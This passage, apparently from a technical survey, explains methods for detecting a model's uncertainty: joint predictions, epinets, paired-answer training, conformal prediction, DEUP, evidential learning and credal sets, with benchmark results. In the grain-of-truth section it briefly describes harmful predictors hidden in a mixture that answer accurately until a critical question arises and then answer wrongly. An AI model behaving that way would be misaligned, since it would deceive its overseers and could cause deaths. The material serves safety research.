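KWIK learners, active learners and ensembles all detect ambiguity by comparing hypotheses. Taylor and colleagues regard this as one of several options. Their alternative is a learner that makes *joint predictions*, each a single probability distribution over the answers to several questions together. With noisy data, a KWIK learner has to represent uncertainty about which hypothesis is correct and about what answer that hypothesis will produce. Joint predictions represent uncertainty only about answers, so nobody has to list or sample the learner's hypotheses. This would help with a predictor that works well but whose inner workings nobody can inspect.

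### Christiano's opaque predictor

Paul Christiano turned this case into a precise problem in *Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital. A system answers 100,000 questions a day by predicting what a person would say, and the person has time to answer only one of them. A day is bad if even one prediction is unacceptable. Christiano asks how the system can use its own predictor to choose which question the person answers, so that it has as few bad days as possible.

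He measures errors by *log loss*. A predictor that gives the correct answer probability *q* loses −log₂ *q* bits, which is 1 bit for a 50% forecast and about 10 bits for a one-in-a-thousand forecast. He assumes that a good enough predictor exists and that, over any sequence of questions, the system's predictor loses at most 10 bits more in total than the good one. He also assumes that a day goes well if the expected extra loss on that day's questions totals less than 1 bit.

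Choosing the question at random is very slow. On a bad day the 100,000 predictions together have at least 1 bit of extra loss, so a random one has at least 1/100,000 of a bit on average. The total can't exceed 10 bits, so there could be up to 1,000,000 bad days, or about 2,700 years.

If the predictor keeps an explicit distribution over hypotheses, and assigns at least a thousandth of the probability to hypotheses as good as the good predictor, the limit falls to 1,000 bad days. To achieve this, the system asks each day about the question that divides the hypotheses most. Christiano doubts that any strategy can guarantee fewer than about 1,000, or formally the smaller of 2¹⁰ and 100,000. In the worst case, there are about a thousand equally likely models, and each makes an odd prediction on a different question. Each answer then eliminates only one model, as in the search for the fatal combination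 of drugs.

For an opaque predictor he would be happy with a limit of 2¹⁰, or with any limit that doesn't grow with the number of questions. He has in mind systems that break a question into smaller ones. To estimate how many 100-bit primes there are, a person might ask the system how many begin with 10, then how many begin with 101, and so on. There are far too many possible questions to count, and an absurd answer to one of them can spoil the answer to the original question.

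High expected loss on a question doesn't mean that a predictor will answer it badly, because a good predictor might do no better. A predictor that gives 50% for both the fair coin and the trick coin has an expected loss of 1 bit on each. A good predictor would also lose 1 bit on the fair coin, but it might lose nothing on the trick coin. Finding bad answers therefore requires estimating the difference between the two predictors' losses, and Christiano sees no clear way to do this from the opaque predictor's forecasts. He adds that none of the standard measures for choosing questions seems to work in the worst case.

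### What a second answer adds

A joint prediction shows the difference between the coins without referring to hypotheses. If two people label a tank picture independently, the two ensemble members that gave it a 0.9 and a 0.1 chance of being Soviet will together predict the pair of labels differently from two members that both gave it a 0.5 chance.

| Forecast | Members at 0.9 and 0.1 | Members at 0.5 and 0.5 |
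|---|---|---|
| One label is "Soviet" | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both labels are "Soviet" | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| The second is "Soviet" if the first is | 0.82 | 0.50 |

The 0.41 is the average of 0.9² and 0.1². Someone who saw only the table, and not the members, could tell that a label would be informative in the first case and useless in the second. In the first case, one label gives 0.32 bits of information about the next label. This is less than the 0.53 bits it gives about which member is right, because the next label is itself noisy. The information one label gives about a run of further labels approaches 0.53 bits as the run gets longer.

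Joint predictions can also capture how the answers to different questions are related. If the type rule and the brightness rule are equally likely, a sunny American tank has a 50% chance of the label "Soviet", and so does a cloudy Soviet tank. The joint prediction also captures that the two pictures will get opposite labels, so one answer settles both. A system could rank questions by how much an answer would change its other predictions.

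That ranking wouldn't solve Christiano's worst case. If only one model in 1,024 gives an odd answer to a question, asking that question yields about 0.011 bits of information on average. A harmless question that splits the models evenly yields up to 1 bit, so the dangerous question stays at the bottom of the list.

Dependence between answers does not always indicate ignorance, either. Rain in one town makes rain in the next town more likely, but seeing it rain teaches a forecaster little about how weather works. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind weather model that represents chance and lack of knowledge separately. It represents chance by drawing 32 random numbers at each step and feeding them into all its layers, so that they shift the forecast for the whole globe together. It represents lack of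 knowledge with an ordinary ensemble of four networks. Although training scored the forecasts one place at a time, the model learned realistic patterns across places because the same 32 numbers affect all of them.

### Epistemic neural networks

Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, use a shared random input to represent lack of knowledge instead. An *epistemic neural network* takes the usual input *x* and also an index *z*, drawn at random from a fixed distribution *P*_Z. To predict several labels together, it uses the same *z* for all of them and then averages over *z*:

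$$\hat{P}(y_1,\dots,y_\tau) = \int P_Z(dz)\prod_{t=1}^{\tau}\hat{P}(y_t \mid x_t, z)$$

If the output doesn't change with *z*, the labels are independent, as with the fair coin. If it does, one label carries information about the others. An ensemble also fits this description, where *z* is the member's number.

Osband and colleagues' own design, the *epinet*, is a small network added to an ordinary classifier. It has a part that learns and a part with fixed random weights, and the outputs of both are added to the classifier's. The fixed part makes the forecasts vary with *z* before training. Training then adjusts the learning part until the total fits the data for every likely *z*. This removes most of the variation where there are data but leaves some elsewhere.

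"Epistemic Neural Networks" describes an experiment in which epinets were added to ResNets already trained on ImageNet, with the original weights frozen. The index was a list of 30 numbers, and the trainable part of the epinet had a single layer of 50 units. On joint log loss, a ResNet with an epinet beat an ensemble of 100 ResNet-50s while using fewer parameters than two of them. An ordinary test would have missed the improvement because accuracy on single pictures barely changed.

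They also prove that this difference can matter for decisions. A network can have small log loss on single questions and still lead to actions no better than random guesses, whereas small joint log loss guarantees actions that are close to the best. For example, the trick coin's next ten tosses are certain to match, so a bet on a match is sure to win. Someone who multiplied ten separate 50% forecasts would put the chance of a match at one in 512 and turn the bet down.

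The guarantee requires the joint forecasts to be good for the questions that the decision involves, which is hard to test. Osband and colleagues note that a test might need a very large random set of pictures before joint scores distinguish networks that single-picture scores don't, so they used a special sampling scheme. They also call the design of the fixed part essential for good performance, and the builder has to choose the size of that part's output. The strength of the warning therefore still depends on a setting, as it did with the scale of the starting weights in Young's formula.

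### Training on pairs of answers

Ensembles and epinets have to get their uncertainty from assumptions, because ordinary training data contain only one answer to each question. In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) collect two answers to each question. They compare the model to a student who may peek at someone else's answer. A student who knows the subject gains nothing by peeking, so the amount of copying shows how much the student doesn't know.

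1. Ask two people, independently, for an answer to each training question.
2. Train the model to predict the first answer from the question, and the second from the question and the first answer.
3. In use, let the model produce an answer *y* to a new question, and record its probability *p*(*y*).
4. Present *y* to the model as if a person had given it, and record the probability *p*(*y* | *y*) that the second person says the same.

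If the pair predictions are *calibrated*, meaning that the predicted frequencies match the real ones, the expected squared error of *p*(*y*) is

$$V = p(y)\,\bigl(p(y \mid y) - p(y)\bigr)$$

For the members at 0.9 and 0.1, *V* is 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16. Its square root is 0.4, the distance of each member's forecast from the average of 0.5. For the members at 0.5, *V* is zero. *V* also gives a confidence interval, since the error exceeds √(*V*/β) with probability at most β. If *V* is 0.0005, the forecast is within 10 percentage points of the truth at least 95% of the time.

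The same two numbers limit how often the model gives an answer that no informed person would give. That probability is on average at most 1 − *C*, where

$$C = \frac{p(y)}{p(y \mid y)}$$

For the trick coin, *C* is 0.5/1 = 0.5, so the chance of naming an impossible result is at most 1 − *C* = 0.5, which is correct. A system can decline to answer whenever 1 − *C* is above a chosen limit.

Johnson and colleagues tested the method on small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people. The models predicted what share of people would choose each label and how large the squared error of that prediction would be. A harder version of the test added extra classes and scrambled the middle of each picture. The errors in the table are totals over all labels. SNGP is a type of network designed to give better uncertainty estimates.

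| Method | Predicted error | Actual error | Predicted error, harder version | Actual error, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Epinet | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.087 | 0.163 |
| Pairs, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pairs, SNGP network | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's actual error nearly tripled on the harder version, but its predicted error stayed the same. All eight members had the same difficulty with the scrambled pictures, so they didn't disagree. Two people who saw the same picture agreed more than the model's forecasts implied, and only a model trained on pairs could detect this. On a measure of the mismatch between predicted and actual errors, where lower is better, the pair methods scored 0.009 and 0.018 on the ordinary version, the ensemble 0.039 and the epinet 0.056. The epinet's advantage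 over ensembles in Osband and colleagues' tests therefore doesn't hold on every measure.

In another experiment, Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model on true statements about the digits of π, with early digits appearing more often than late ones. They then asked it about digit 2,506, which it hadn't learned. *C* was 0.53 for the statement that the digit is even, 0.28 for the statement that its name has five letters and 0.09 for a statement that spelled out "seven". If all ten digits were equally likely, these figures would be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Over the first 3,000 digits, the share of false statements was usually a little below 1 − *C*, as the theory predicts. A few values of *C* were above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and some malformed answers gave values of 10,000 or more. Johnson and colleagues therefore suggest rejecting answers whose *C* is far from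 1 in either direction.

They also trained a model to imitate experts who cross a frozen lake. The experts always know which patch of ice is unsafe, but the model sees it only half the time. With plain imitation, the model would cross at random when the patch is hidden. With a limit of 0.05 on the distance between *C* and 1, the model crossed only when the patch was visible and otherwise walked around the lake. This worked only if both demonstrations in each training pair involved the same unsafe patch.

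Pairs don't solve the tank problem. Two analysts would both label every sunny training picture "Soviet", so a model that relies on brightness would predict two "Soviet" labels for a sunny American tank, with no sign of copying. The guarantees hold only on average, over questions like those in training. The method also measures how well a model predicts people, so it can't reveal a mistake that the people share. And it needs two answers to each question, but some questions have only one, such as whether a particular patient survived.

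With only one label per case, a builder can check only a weaker property. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) calls a model that outputs a distribution over the possible values of a probability epistemically calibrated if, among all cases given the same distribution, the event's frequency matches the distribution's mean. A model with accurate means could pass this check even if its distributions were far too wide or far too narrow in every case.

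### Uses with language models

In language models, joint predictions have mostly been useful for choosing which labels to collect. *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2022) used epinets to decide which examples people should label. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) applied epistemic neural networks to reward models trained on people's choices between two responses. Training penalises the distance between the weights and their random starting values, so that different values of *z* continue to give different rewards.

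Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, report a much larger gain with Google's Gemma models. Their system updated the reward model and the language model as people's choices came in, and it used the reward model's uncertainty to direct exploration. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched a standard method that had 200,000. By extrapolation, they expect a million choices to match a billion. The tenfold reduction in choices comes from several changes at once, including a small bonus added to every training signal, so it doesn't show how much the epistemic network contributed. A system that learns quickly from its questions may also still be poor at recognizing, in use, when it should ask one.

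*Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) describes a method that needs no extra training. It asks a language model for a program, adds that program to the prompt and asks again. It then groups equivalent programs and measures how strongly later answers depend on earlier ones. If there is no dependence, it treats the program as probably correct. This resembles Johnson and colleagues' peeking, but the model hasn't been trained on independent pairs, so their guarantee doesn't apply. If the model wrote the same wrong program every time, the method would find no dependence and treat that program as probably correct.

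### De Finetti's theorem

A joint prediction over exchangeable answers always amounts to a weighted set of hypotheses. Answers are *exchangeable* if the probability of a sequence of them doesn't depend on their order. Bruno de Finetti proved that any infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if someone had first drawn a hidden rule at random and then generated every item independently from it. The possible rules are the hypotheses, weighted by their probability of being drawn. For repeated yes-or-no answers to one question, the rule is a probability *p*, and the chance of *n* yeses in a row is the average of *pⁿ* over the possible values of *p*.

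In any such mixture, two yeses are at least as likely as they would be if the answers were independent, so no set of hypotheses can account for a joint prediction that makes them less likely. Johnson and colleagues' image models sometimes made this error, producing negative values of *V*, and the researchers added a penalty to discourage it.

Short joint predictions don't determine the mixture, though. The 0.41 chance of two "Soviet" labels fits equal weights on probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, but it also fits weights of 32% on a probability of 0, 32% on 1 and 36% on 0.5. The two mixtures give the same predictions for runs of three labels. They first differ at four, where the chance that all the labels are "Soviet" is 0.328 under the first mixture and 0.343 under the second. A system that predicts only pairs can estimate how far off its forecast typically is, but it can't identify which hypotheses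 it is uncertain between.

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) extends the pair method to *k* labels per question, which recovers more of the mixture. Its guarantee requires a number of examples that grows as the number of possible labels to the power *k*. With ten possible labels, going from two labels per question to four multiplies that factor by 100.

The remaining advantages are practical. Osband and colleagues prove that an epistemic network can reproduce any method that samples weights for a given network, and that some epistemic networks, such as the epinet, represent mixtures that no sampling of those weights could produce. The hypotheses therefore no longer have to be settings of one particular network. Joint predictions are also easier to test, because a builder who knows several of the answers can score a joint prediction directly, whereas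 nobody can observe the true distribution over weights. And joint predictions still make sense when order matters, which de Finetti's theorem doesn't cover. Order would matter, for example, if the Soviets began to disguise their tanks once the classifier was in use.

### A grain of truth

Since a mixture may leave out the right rule, joint predictions need some substitute for realizability. Jessica Taylor proposed one in MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, the 2016 talk with the lion example. Let *Q*(*f*) be the probability that the system initially gives to a rule *f*, and let *P*(*f*) be the probability that a suitably informed system would give it. The *grain-of-truth* assumption is that, for some number *k*,

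$$Q(f) \ge \frac{1}{k}P(f) \quad \text{for every } f$$

The system's beliefs are a mixture in which the right beliefs have a weight of at least 1/*k*. Nobody has to know which part is right, and that part can itself be uncertain.

The assumption limits the system's total extra loss. The probability that *Q* gives to any set of observed answers *D* is the sum of *Q*(*f*) over the rules that produce those answers, and the same holds for *P*. Adding up the inequality over these rules gives *Q*(*D*) ≥ *P*(*D*)/*k*. Taking logarithms and reversing the signs gives

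$$-\log_2 Q(D) \le -\log_2 P(D) + \log_2 k$$

So the system loses at most log₂ *k* bits more than the informed one, however many answers it sees. When *k* is 1,024, this bound is the 10 bits in Christiano's problem. Even if the right beliefs start with a weight of one in a million, the extra loss is at most 20 bits.

The bound covers only answers that the system receives. In Christiano's problem it receives one answer in 100,000, which is why a limit of 10 bits could allow a million bad days. The bound also doesn't control when the loss occurs. If the informed system is certain of every answer, 10 bits allow three mistakes made with 90% confidence, or one made with 99.9% confidence. One mistake is enough to cause a death if the system approves the fatal combination of drugs. A harmful part of the mixture, like Taylor's bad predictors, could predict accurately until such a question came up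 and then answer it wrongly.

Exact joint predictions are also infeasible for any realistic set of questions, since a full table for just 40 yes-or-no questions has about a trillion entries. Taylor and colleagues accept that a usable system would need good approximations. Taylor described the work on the grain-of-truth assumption as incomplete, but initial results suggested that a system could do well and avoid catastrophic behaviour in at least some settings, such as online supervised learning, where it receives correct answers as it learns.

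## Distances, prediction sets and learned error estimates

The models in an ensemble can all make the same mistake, and so can the people whose answers train a joint prediction. When that happens, the method gives no sign that the system should ask a human. A system can also represent uncertainty by measuring how far a new case is from those it has learned, outputting a set of possible answers, predicting its own error or giving a range of probabilities. These methods make different assumptions, so they fail in different cases.

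### Distance from known cases

The simplest rule of this kind flags any input that is too far from the nearest training example. It assumes that similar inputs have similar answers. Some of the theory of asking for help relies on a related assumption, called local generalization.

A *Gaussian process* (GP) expresses this assumption as a probability distribution over functions. A function's values at nearby inputs are strongly correlated, and its values at distant inputs are almost independent. A formula called the *kernel* sets the correlation. A common choice is

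$$k(x, x') = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

where the length scale ℓ controls how quickly the correlation falls with distance. Once the GP has exact answers for some training inputs, its variance at a new input *x*\* is

$$v(x^*) = 1 - k_*^{\top} K^{-1} k_*$$

Here *k*\_\* lists the correlations between *x*\* and the training inputs, and *K* contains the correlations among the training inputs. The variance is zero at a training input and approaches 1 far from all of them. It measures how much the infinitely many functions that fit the data differ at *x*\*, and a GP calculates it without sampling any of them.

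The result depends on the features that define distance. Suppose each tank picture has two features, brightness (1 for sunny, 0 for cloudy) and outline (1 for a Soviet tank, 0 for an American one). The training data are one sunny Soviet tank, labeled +1, and one cloudy American tank, labeled −1. With a length scale of 1, a GP gives these results for a sunny American tank.

| Features that define distance | Forecast | Variance |
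|---|---|---|
| Brightness | +1 (Soviet) | 0 |
| Outline | −1 (US) | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0.46 |

If only brightness counts, the new picture is in the same place as the Soviet one, so the GP makes a wrong prediction with certainty. If both features count, the picture is equally far from the two training examples, and the GP's prediction is uncertain. The amount of uncertainty depends on the length scale ℓ, and raising ℓ to 3 cuts the variance from 0.46 to 0.06.

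The variance formula contains no labels. If both training pictures had been labelled "Soviet" and their features were unchanged, the variance for the new picture would still be 0.46. A distance rule therefore flags unfamiliar cases, including the Soviet tank photographed on the brightest day of the year, whether or not the reasonable rules disagree about them.

Nobody can choose features by hand for millions of varied photographs, so builders often measure distance between the features a neural network has learned. But training can map very different inputs to nearly the same features, a problem called *feature collapse*. For example, a network that had learned only brightness would give sunny photographs of both kinds of tank nearly the same features. One remedy is spectral normalization, which constrains the network's weights to help its features preserve the distances between inputs.

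Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, tested spectral normalization on problems where they could calculate how uncertain a learner should be. Epistemic uncertainty estimates from a Gaussian process (GP) on top of a spectrally normalized network had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the correct values, compared with 0.38 for a similar method without the normalization. The two methods also used different GP constructions, but adding spectral normalization to four other methods that rely on one network's features raised their correlations by 0.10 to 0.11, while adding it to ensembles made no difference.

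The same researchers trained models on measurements of white wines and checked whether the models' uncertainty rose for red ones. The table gives the chance that a random red wine gets a higher uncertainty score than a random white one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the last column, they compared red and white wines that were equally far from the training data.

| Score | All wines | Wines matched for distance |
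|---|---|---|
| Distance from the training data | 0.982 | 0.537 |
| Gaussian process | 0.979 | 0.566 |
| Ensemble of neural networks | 0.968 | 0.666 |
| Classifier trained to tell red from white | 0.997 | 0.954 |

The classifier's score shows that the matched red wines still combined the measurements in unusual ways, but this barely affected the GP. The ensemble did somewhat better because its members disagreed more about red wines.

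A GP's assumptions about how the true function behaves between data points can also be wrong. In *DEUP*, Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021) fitted a GP to points at the two ends of an interval. In the gap, its estimated uncertainty range was too narrow to include the true function. After five more points, its estimated uncertainty was close to zero everywhere, so a learner relying on it would have had no reason to keep exploring.

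### Sets of answers with guaranteed coverage

*Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues set out in a 2005 book, works with any classifier and outputs a set of labels that contains the right one at a chosen rate. It doesn't need a correct hypothesis. The most common version, split conformal prediction, has five steps.

1. Train the classifier on part of the labelled data.
2. Run it on *n* other labelled cases, called the calibration set.
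3. Score each of these cases as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the right label.
4. Choose an acceptable error rate α, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and use the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
5. For a new case, score every possible label in the same way and output all those at or below the threshold.

Suppose the tank classifier goes by brightness, and its 19 calibration pictures follow the same pattern as the training pictures, though some are hazy. Their scores are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.07, 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.12, 0.14, 0.17, 0.21, 0.26, 0.33, 0.41, 0.52 and 0.70. For 95% coverage, the threshold is the 19th-smallest score (20 × 0.95 = 19), which is 0.70, so the prediction set includes every label with a probability of at least 30%.

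If the classifier gives a new picture a 90% chance of being Soviet, the set is {Soviet}. If it gives a 60% chance, both labels qualify and the system can ask the analyst. For 90% coverage, the threshold drops to the score at position 18, which is 0.52. A label then needs a probability of at least 48%, so the system no longer asks when the chance is 60%. Some robots use the same rule and ask a person when the set contains more than one action.

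The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. If the new picture is exchangeable with the 19 calibration pictures, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. It has a one in 20 chance of being the highest, and otherwise the set includes the right label. The guarantee holds even if the classifier is poor, but a poor classifier needs larger sets.

The 95% coverage is an average over new cases and over possible calibration sets. With only 19 calibration pictures, there is about a 14% chance that the resulting threshold covers fewer than 90% of later pictures. More calibration data make this less likely, but they don't make the coverage equal for every kind of picture. If 90% of pictures are clear and the prediction sets are always right for those, the prediction sets can be wrong for half of the hazy ones and still reach 95% overall.

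In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) measured this on images that many people had labelled, treating the share of people who chose each label as its true probability. With a target of 90% coverage, a method that uses the score above achieved 90.0% on average on one collection of microscope images, but only 74% of the individual images had sets that met the target. On synthetic data, the figures were 89.7% and 61%. Another conformal method raised the share of microscope images that met the target to 79%, but its sets contained 1.8 labels on average instead of 1.5.

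Under distribution shift, the new pictures are no longer exchangeable with the calibration pictures, so the argument about ranks doesn't apply. The brightness classifier gives a sunny American tank a 99% chance of being Soviet, so the label "US" scores 0.99 and is excluded, which leaves the set {Soviet}. If half of the pictures in the field reverse the old pattern, coverage falls from 95% to about 48%. The sets stay small, so the system doesn't ask a human more often.

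A system also can't determine from a two-label set whether it would learn anything from an answer. For example, the set for the next toss of a fair coin is {heads, tails} no matter how many tosses the system has seen.

### Learning to predict errors

Lahlou and colleagues argue that measures of disagreement don't capture errors caused by the wrong hypothesis class or a biased training process. They instead propose direct epistemic uncertainty prediction (DEUP), which trains a second model to predict the first model's errors.

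1. Train the main model.
2. Run it on labelled cases that were not in its training data, and record its loss on each.
3. Train a second model to predict that loss from the input *x*. Call its prediction *e*(*x*).
4. Estimate *a*(*x*), the loss that even a perfect model would have because the outcome is random.
5. Take the difference as the epistemic uncertainty:

$$u(x) = e(x) - a(x)$$

With squared error as the loss, a 50% forecast loses 0.25 on any toss of either the fair coin or the trick coin, so *e* is 0.25 for both. A perfect model would also lose 0.25 on the fair coin but nothing on the trick coin, so *u* is zero for the fair coin and 0.25 for the trick coin.

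The method therefore needs a separate estimate of the noise. Lahlou and colleagues suggest measuring the same input several times, or setting *a* to zero if the process is known to be noiseless. When no estimate is available, they treat *e* itself as a cautious upper bound. A system that used *e* this way would ask about the fair coin as readily as about the trick coin.

The predicted errors can reveal a mistake that every member of an ensemble shares, if the labelled cases in step 2 include examples of it. If those cases are only sunny Soviet tanks and cloudy American ones, the brightness classifier makes no errors on them, and the second model learns to predict zero error everywhere. The classifier would mislabel a sunny American tank, so including one would give the second model an error to learn from.

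A system that queries people gets such evidence over time, because each newly labelled case can test the current model before it joins the training data. Retraining then usually reduces the error at that point, so the recorded error becomes out of date. Lahlou and colleagues therefore give the second model inputs besides *x*, such as how densely the training data cover the area and how much the predictions of a GP or ensemble vary there. In their experiments, *x* alone was not enough. With these inputs, the second model can learn that errors tend to be larger where data are sparse, and apply this to regions it was not trained on. But density has the same weakness as distance, since a measure based on brightness alone would place a photo of an American tank in sunshine in a well-covered area.

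### Networks that output a distribution over probabilities

*Evidential deep learning* trains one network to output its uncertainty directly. For each label, the network outputs a positive number that works like a count of past observations. With two labels and counts α₁ and α₂, the forecast for the first label is α₁/(α₁ + α₂), and a larger total means more certainty about that forecast. Counts of 1 and 1 give a forecast of 50% and represent no knowledge, while counts of 50 and 50 give the same forecast but represent strong evidence for an even chance. Observing the first label once would raise the forecast to 67% in the first case and 50.5% in the second.

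The method needs only one network and one pass through it. Ulmer and colleagues tried it on the iris about equally far from all three species. An ensemble and dropout had both favoured two of the species without evidence, but the evidential network's output was almost uniform, which is closer to "don't know".

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, argue that the usual training doesn't reward an honest report of ignorance. Suppose the data are two coin tosses, one head and one tail, and let *Q* be the network's distribution over the coin's probability of heads, θ. A common loss draws θ from *Q* and averages the squared error. For these two tosses, it equals

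$$0.25 + \mathbb{E}_{Q}\left[(\theta - 0.5)^2\right]$$

A uniform *Q*, which is reasonable after so little evidence, has a loss of 0.33. A *Q* with all its weight on 0.5 has the lowest possible loss, 0.25. So training pushes the network toward certainty that the coin is fair, whether it has seen two tosses or two million.

Another kind of loss averages the forecasts first and then scores the average. In that case, counts of 1 and 1 have the same loss as counts of 50 and 50, so the data can't determine which the network should output. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) summarises proofs of both problems by Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*

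Developers usually add a penalty for narrow distributions, so the width depends on how strong they make the penalty. With the right loss and penalty, the result is an ordinary Bayesian posterior, with the penalty acting as the prior. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) concludes that there seems to be no loss that is minimized by reporting the true level of epistemic uncertainty, and that learning this level requires a prior.

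Defenders make a more modest claim. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) accepts the theoretical objection but treats evidential learning as a heuristic, and reports that combining a penalty with early stopping can give a useful proxy. Jürgens and colleagues acknowledge that many uses need only a ranking, such as which of two inputs is less familiar. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) instead derives a new training objective from possibility theory, an alternative to probability for representing incomplete knowledge.

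Lahlou and colleagues reply that DEUP's second model also receives information about the training data, not just the input. DEUP has a further advantage, because a builder can observe a model's error on a labelled case, whereas nobody can observe the right distribution over probabilities. But DEUP's last step subtracts an estimate of the noise, so the result is only as good as that estimate.

### Ranges of probability

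A *credal set* is a set of probability distributions that includes every mixture of its members. For two labels, it is a range of probabilities for one of them. It can represent the chance of heads as exactly 50% for a coin known to be fair, and as anything from 0% to 100% for a coin about which nothing is known.

One way to compute a credal set is to start with several priors and update each by Bayes' rule. Suppose a builder counts prior belief about a coin as two imaginary tosses but doesn't say how they landed. After three heads in four real tosses, the forecast is 3/6 if both imaginary tosses were tails and 5/6 if both were heads, so the range is 50% to 83%. After 300 heads in 400 tosses, it is 74.6% to 75.1%. The range narrows with more tosses, but its width also depends on the choice of two imaginary tosses. If the builder allowed any number of imaginary tosses, the range would stay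 at 0% to 100% however many real tosses there were.

The range affects decisions. An even-money bet of $100 on the fair coin has an average value of zero. The same bet on the completely unknown coin could have an average value anywhere from a $100 loss to a $100 gain. A cautious system could accept the first bet but ask for more information before accepting the second.

Builders can form a credal set from an ensemble of neural networks by including all the forecasts between those of its members. If two members give a 10% and a 90% chance that a sunny photo of an American tank shows a Soviet one, the wide range shows their disagreement. If both classify by brightness and give 98% and 99%, the range is narrow and far from the truth. Hofman and colleagues tested several methods for building credal sets on images with many human labels, and found that methods whose sets included the true probabilities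 more often also produced larger sets. A large enough set always contains the truth, but a system that used it would ask about everything.

### Whether the two kinds of uncertainty can be separated

DEUP subtracts one kind of uncertainty from the total, and the entropy formula for ensembles splits the total into two kinds. Hüllermeier and Waegeman, who helped make this distinction standard in machine learning, noted that it depends on the features a learner receives. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) goes further and calls the distinction a modelling convention, since changing the model or features can move the same variation from one kind to the other. Bengs and colleagues add that the data contain no true value for epistemic uncertainty, because it also depends on the learner's prior assumptions.

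The formulas have problems even for a fixed model. According to Jürgens and colleagues, Wimmer and colleagues questioned in 2023 whether it makes sense to write total uncertainty as a sum of the two kinds. Suppose a learner considers every probability of heads from 0 to 1 equally likely. Its forecast for the next toss is 50%, so the total entropy is 1 bit. The average entropy over the possible coins is 0.72 bits, which leaves 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty. The learner knows nothing about the coin's bias, yet the formula attributes nearly three quarters of its uncertainty to chance. The 0.28 bits correctly measure how much one toss would reveal about the bias, but not how ignorant the learner is overall.

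*Multidimensional Uncertainty Quantification via Optimal Transport* (2025) argues that any such sum is as arbitrary as its parts. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out that the split is exact only if each model is perfectly calibrated. Otherwise the aleatoric part, which researchers read as chance, includes some ignorance. Young's ensemble, in which every member gave 50% for an unknown but fixed label, is an extreme case. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) notes that the epistemic part can disappear in large models, so that the total mostly follows the aleatoric part.

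Estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty can be highly correlated even when they are accurate, which weakens some of the evidence against current methods. In 2024 Mucsányi and colleagues reported that the estimates had rank correlations of at least 0.78, and concluded that they measured the same thing. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, used images with about 50 human labels each to calculate both kinds directly. The true values had a correlation of 0.87, presumably because models make more avoidable errors on pictures that people also find ambiguous.

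Paplhám and colleagues also cite a proposal by Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) to define uncertainty by the decision it informs. A system deciding whether to query can estimate how much an answer would improve its later decisions. A system deciding whether to defer can estimate its total expected loss, whatever the cause. On this view, a builder doesn't have to settle what epistemic uncertainty is, but can't use one number for every purpose.

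### Comparing the methods

Recent benchmarks support this view. Paplhám and colleagues compared 14 methods on four tasks. The first was to identify the inputs where the model had the largest *regret*, its expected loss beyond that of the best possible predictor. The others were to detect unfamiliar inputs, to choose useful labels in active learning, and to decline the cases with the highest total risk. The table shows how closely the methods' ranking on the regret task matched their ranking on each of the others, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Where there are two figures, the first is for inputs fairly similar to the training data and the second is for very different ones.

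| Task compared with regret | Everyday objects (CIFAR-10H) | Specialist images (DCIC, median) | Ages of faces (APPA-REAL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting unfamiliar inputs | 0.18 and 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.64 and 0.47 |
| Active learning | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Declining risky cases | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

A method that is good at spotting unfamiliar pictures may therefore be poor at finding the model's avoidable mistakes. The close match in the last row is partly due to the data, since most of these images fall in a similar order whether ranked by total risk or by regret.

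Even perfect knowledge of regret was a poor guide to which labels to request. On the specialist images, choosing the cases with the highest true regret worked about as well as choosing at random, or worse. On the faces it beat random choice, but ordinary scores such as entropy generally did better there too. A model may be badly wrong about an unusual case whose label would do little to improve its predictions on others.

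In a related result, Hofman and colleagues found that, on two tables of data, no method for choosing which cases to label beat picking those where an ordinary network's top two labels had the closest scores. Most methods did no better than random choice. Total uncertainty was consistently a better guide than epistemic uncertainty. They suggest that noise is high near a decision boundary, where labels are useful, and that the estimates of epistemic uncertainty may be too poor. These tests drew the extra cases from the same source as the original data, so they give little evidence about conflict cases like the sunny American tank, which are absent from that source.

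On ordinary photographs, a single network was hard to beat at choosing which cases to decline. Deep ensembles and some credal methods were clearly better than the single network at detecting very unfamiliar pictures. Evidential methods were consistently worse than the single network at choosing which cases to decline and among the worst at detecting unfamiliar pictures, which weakens the defence that they at least rank inputs well.

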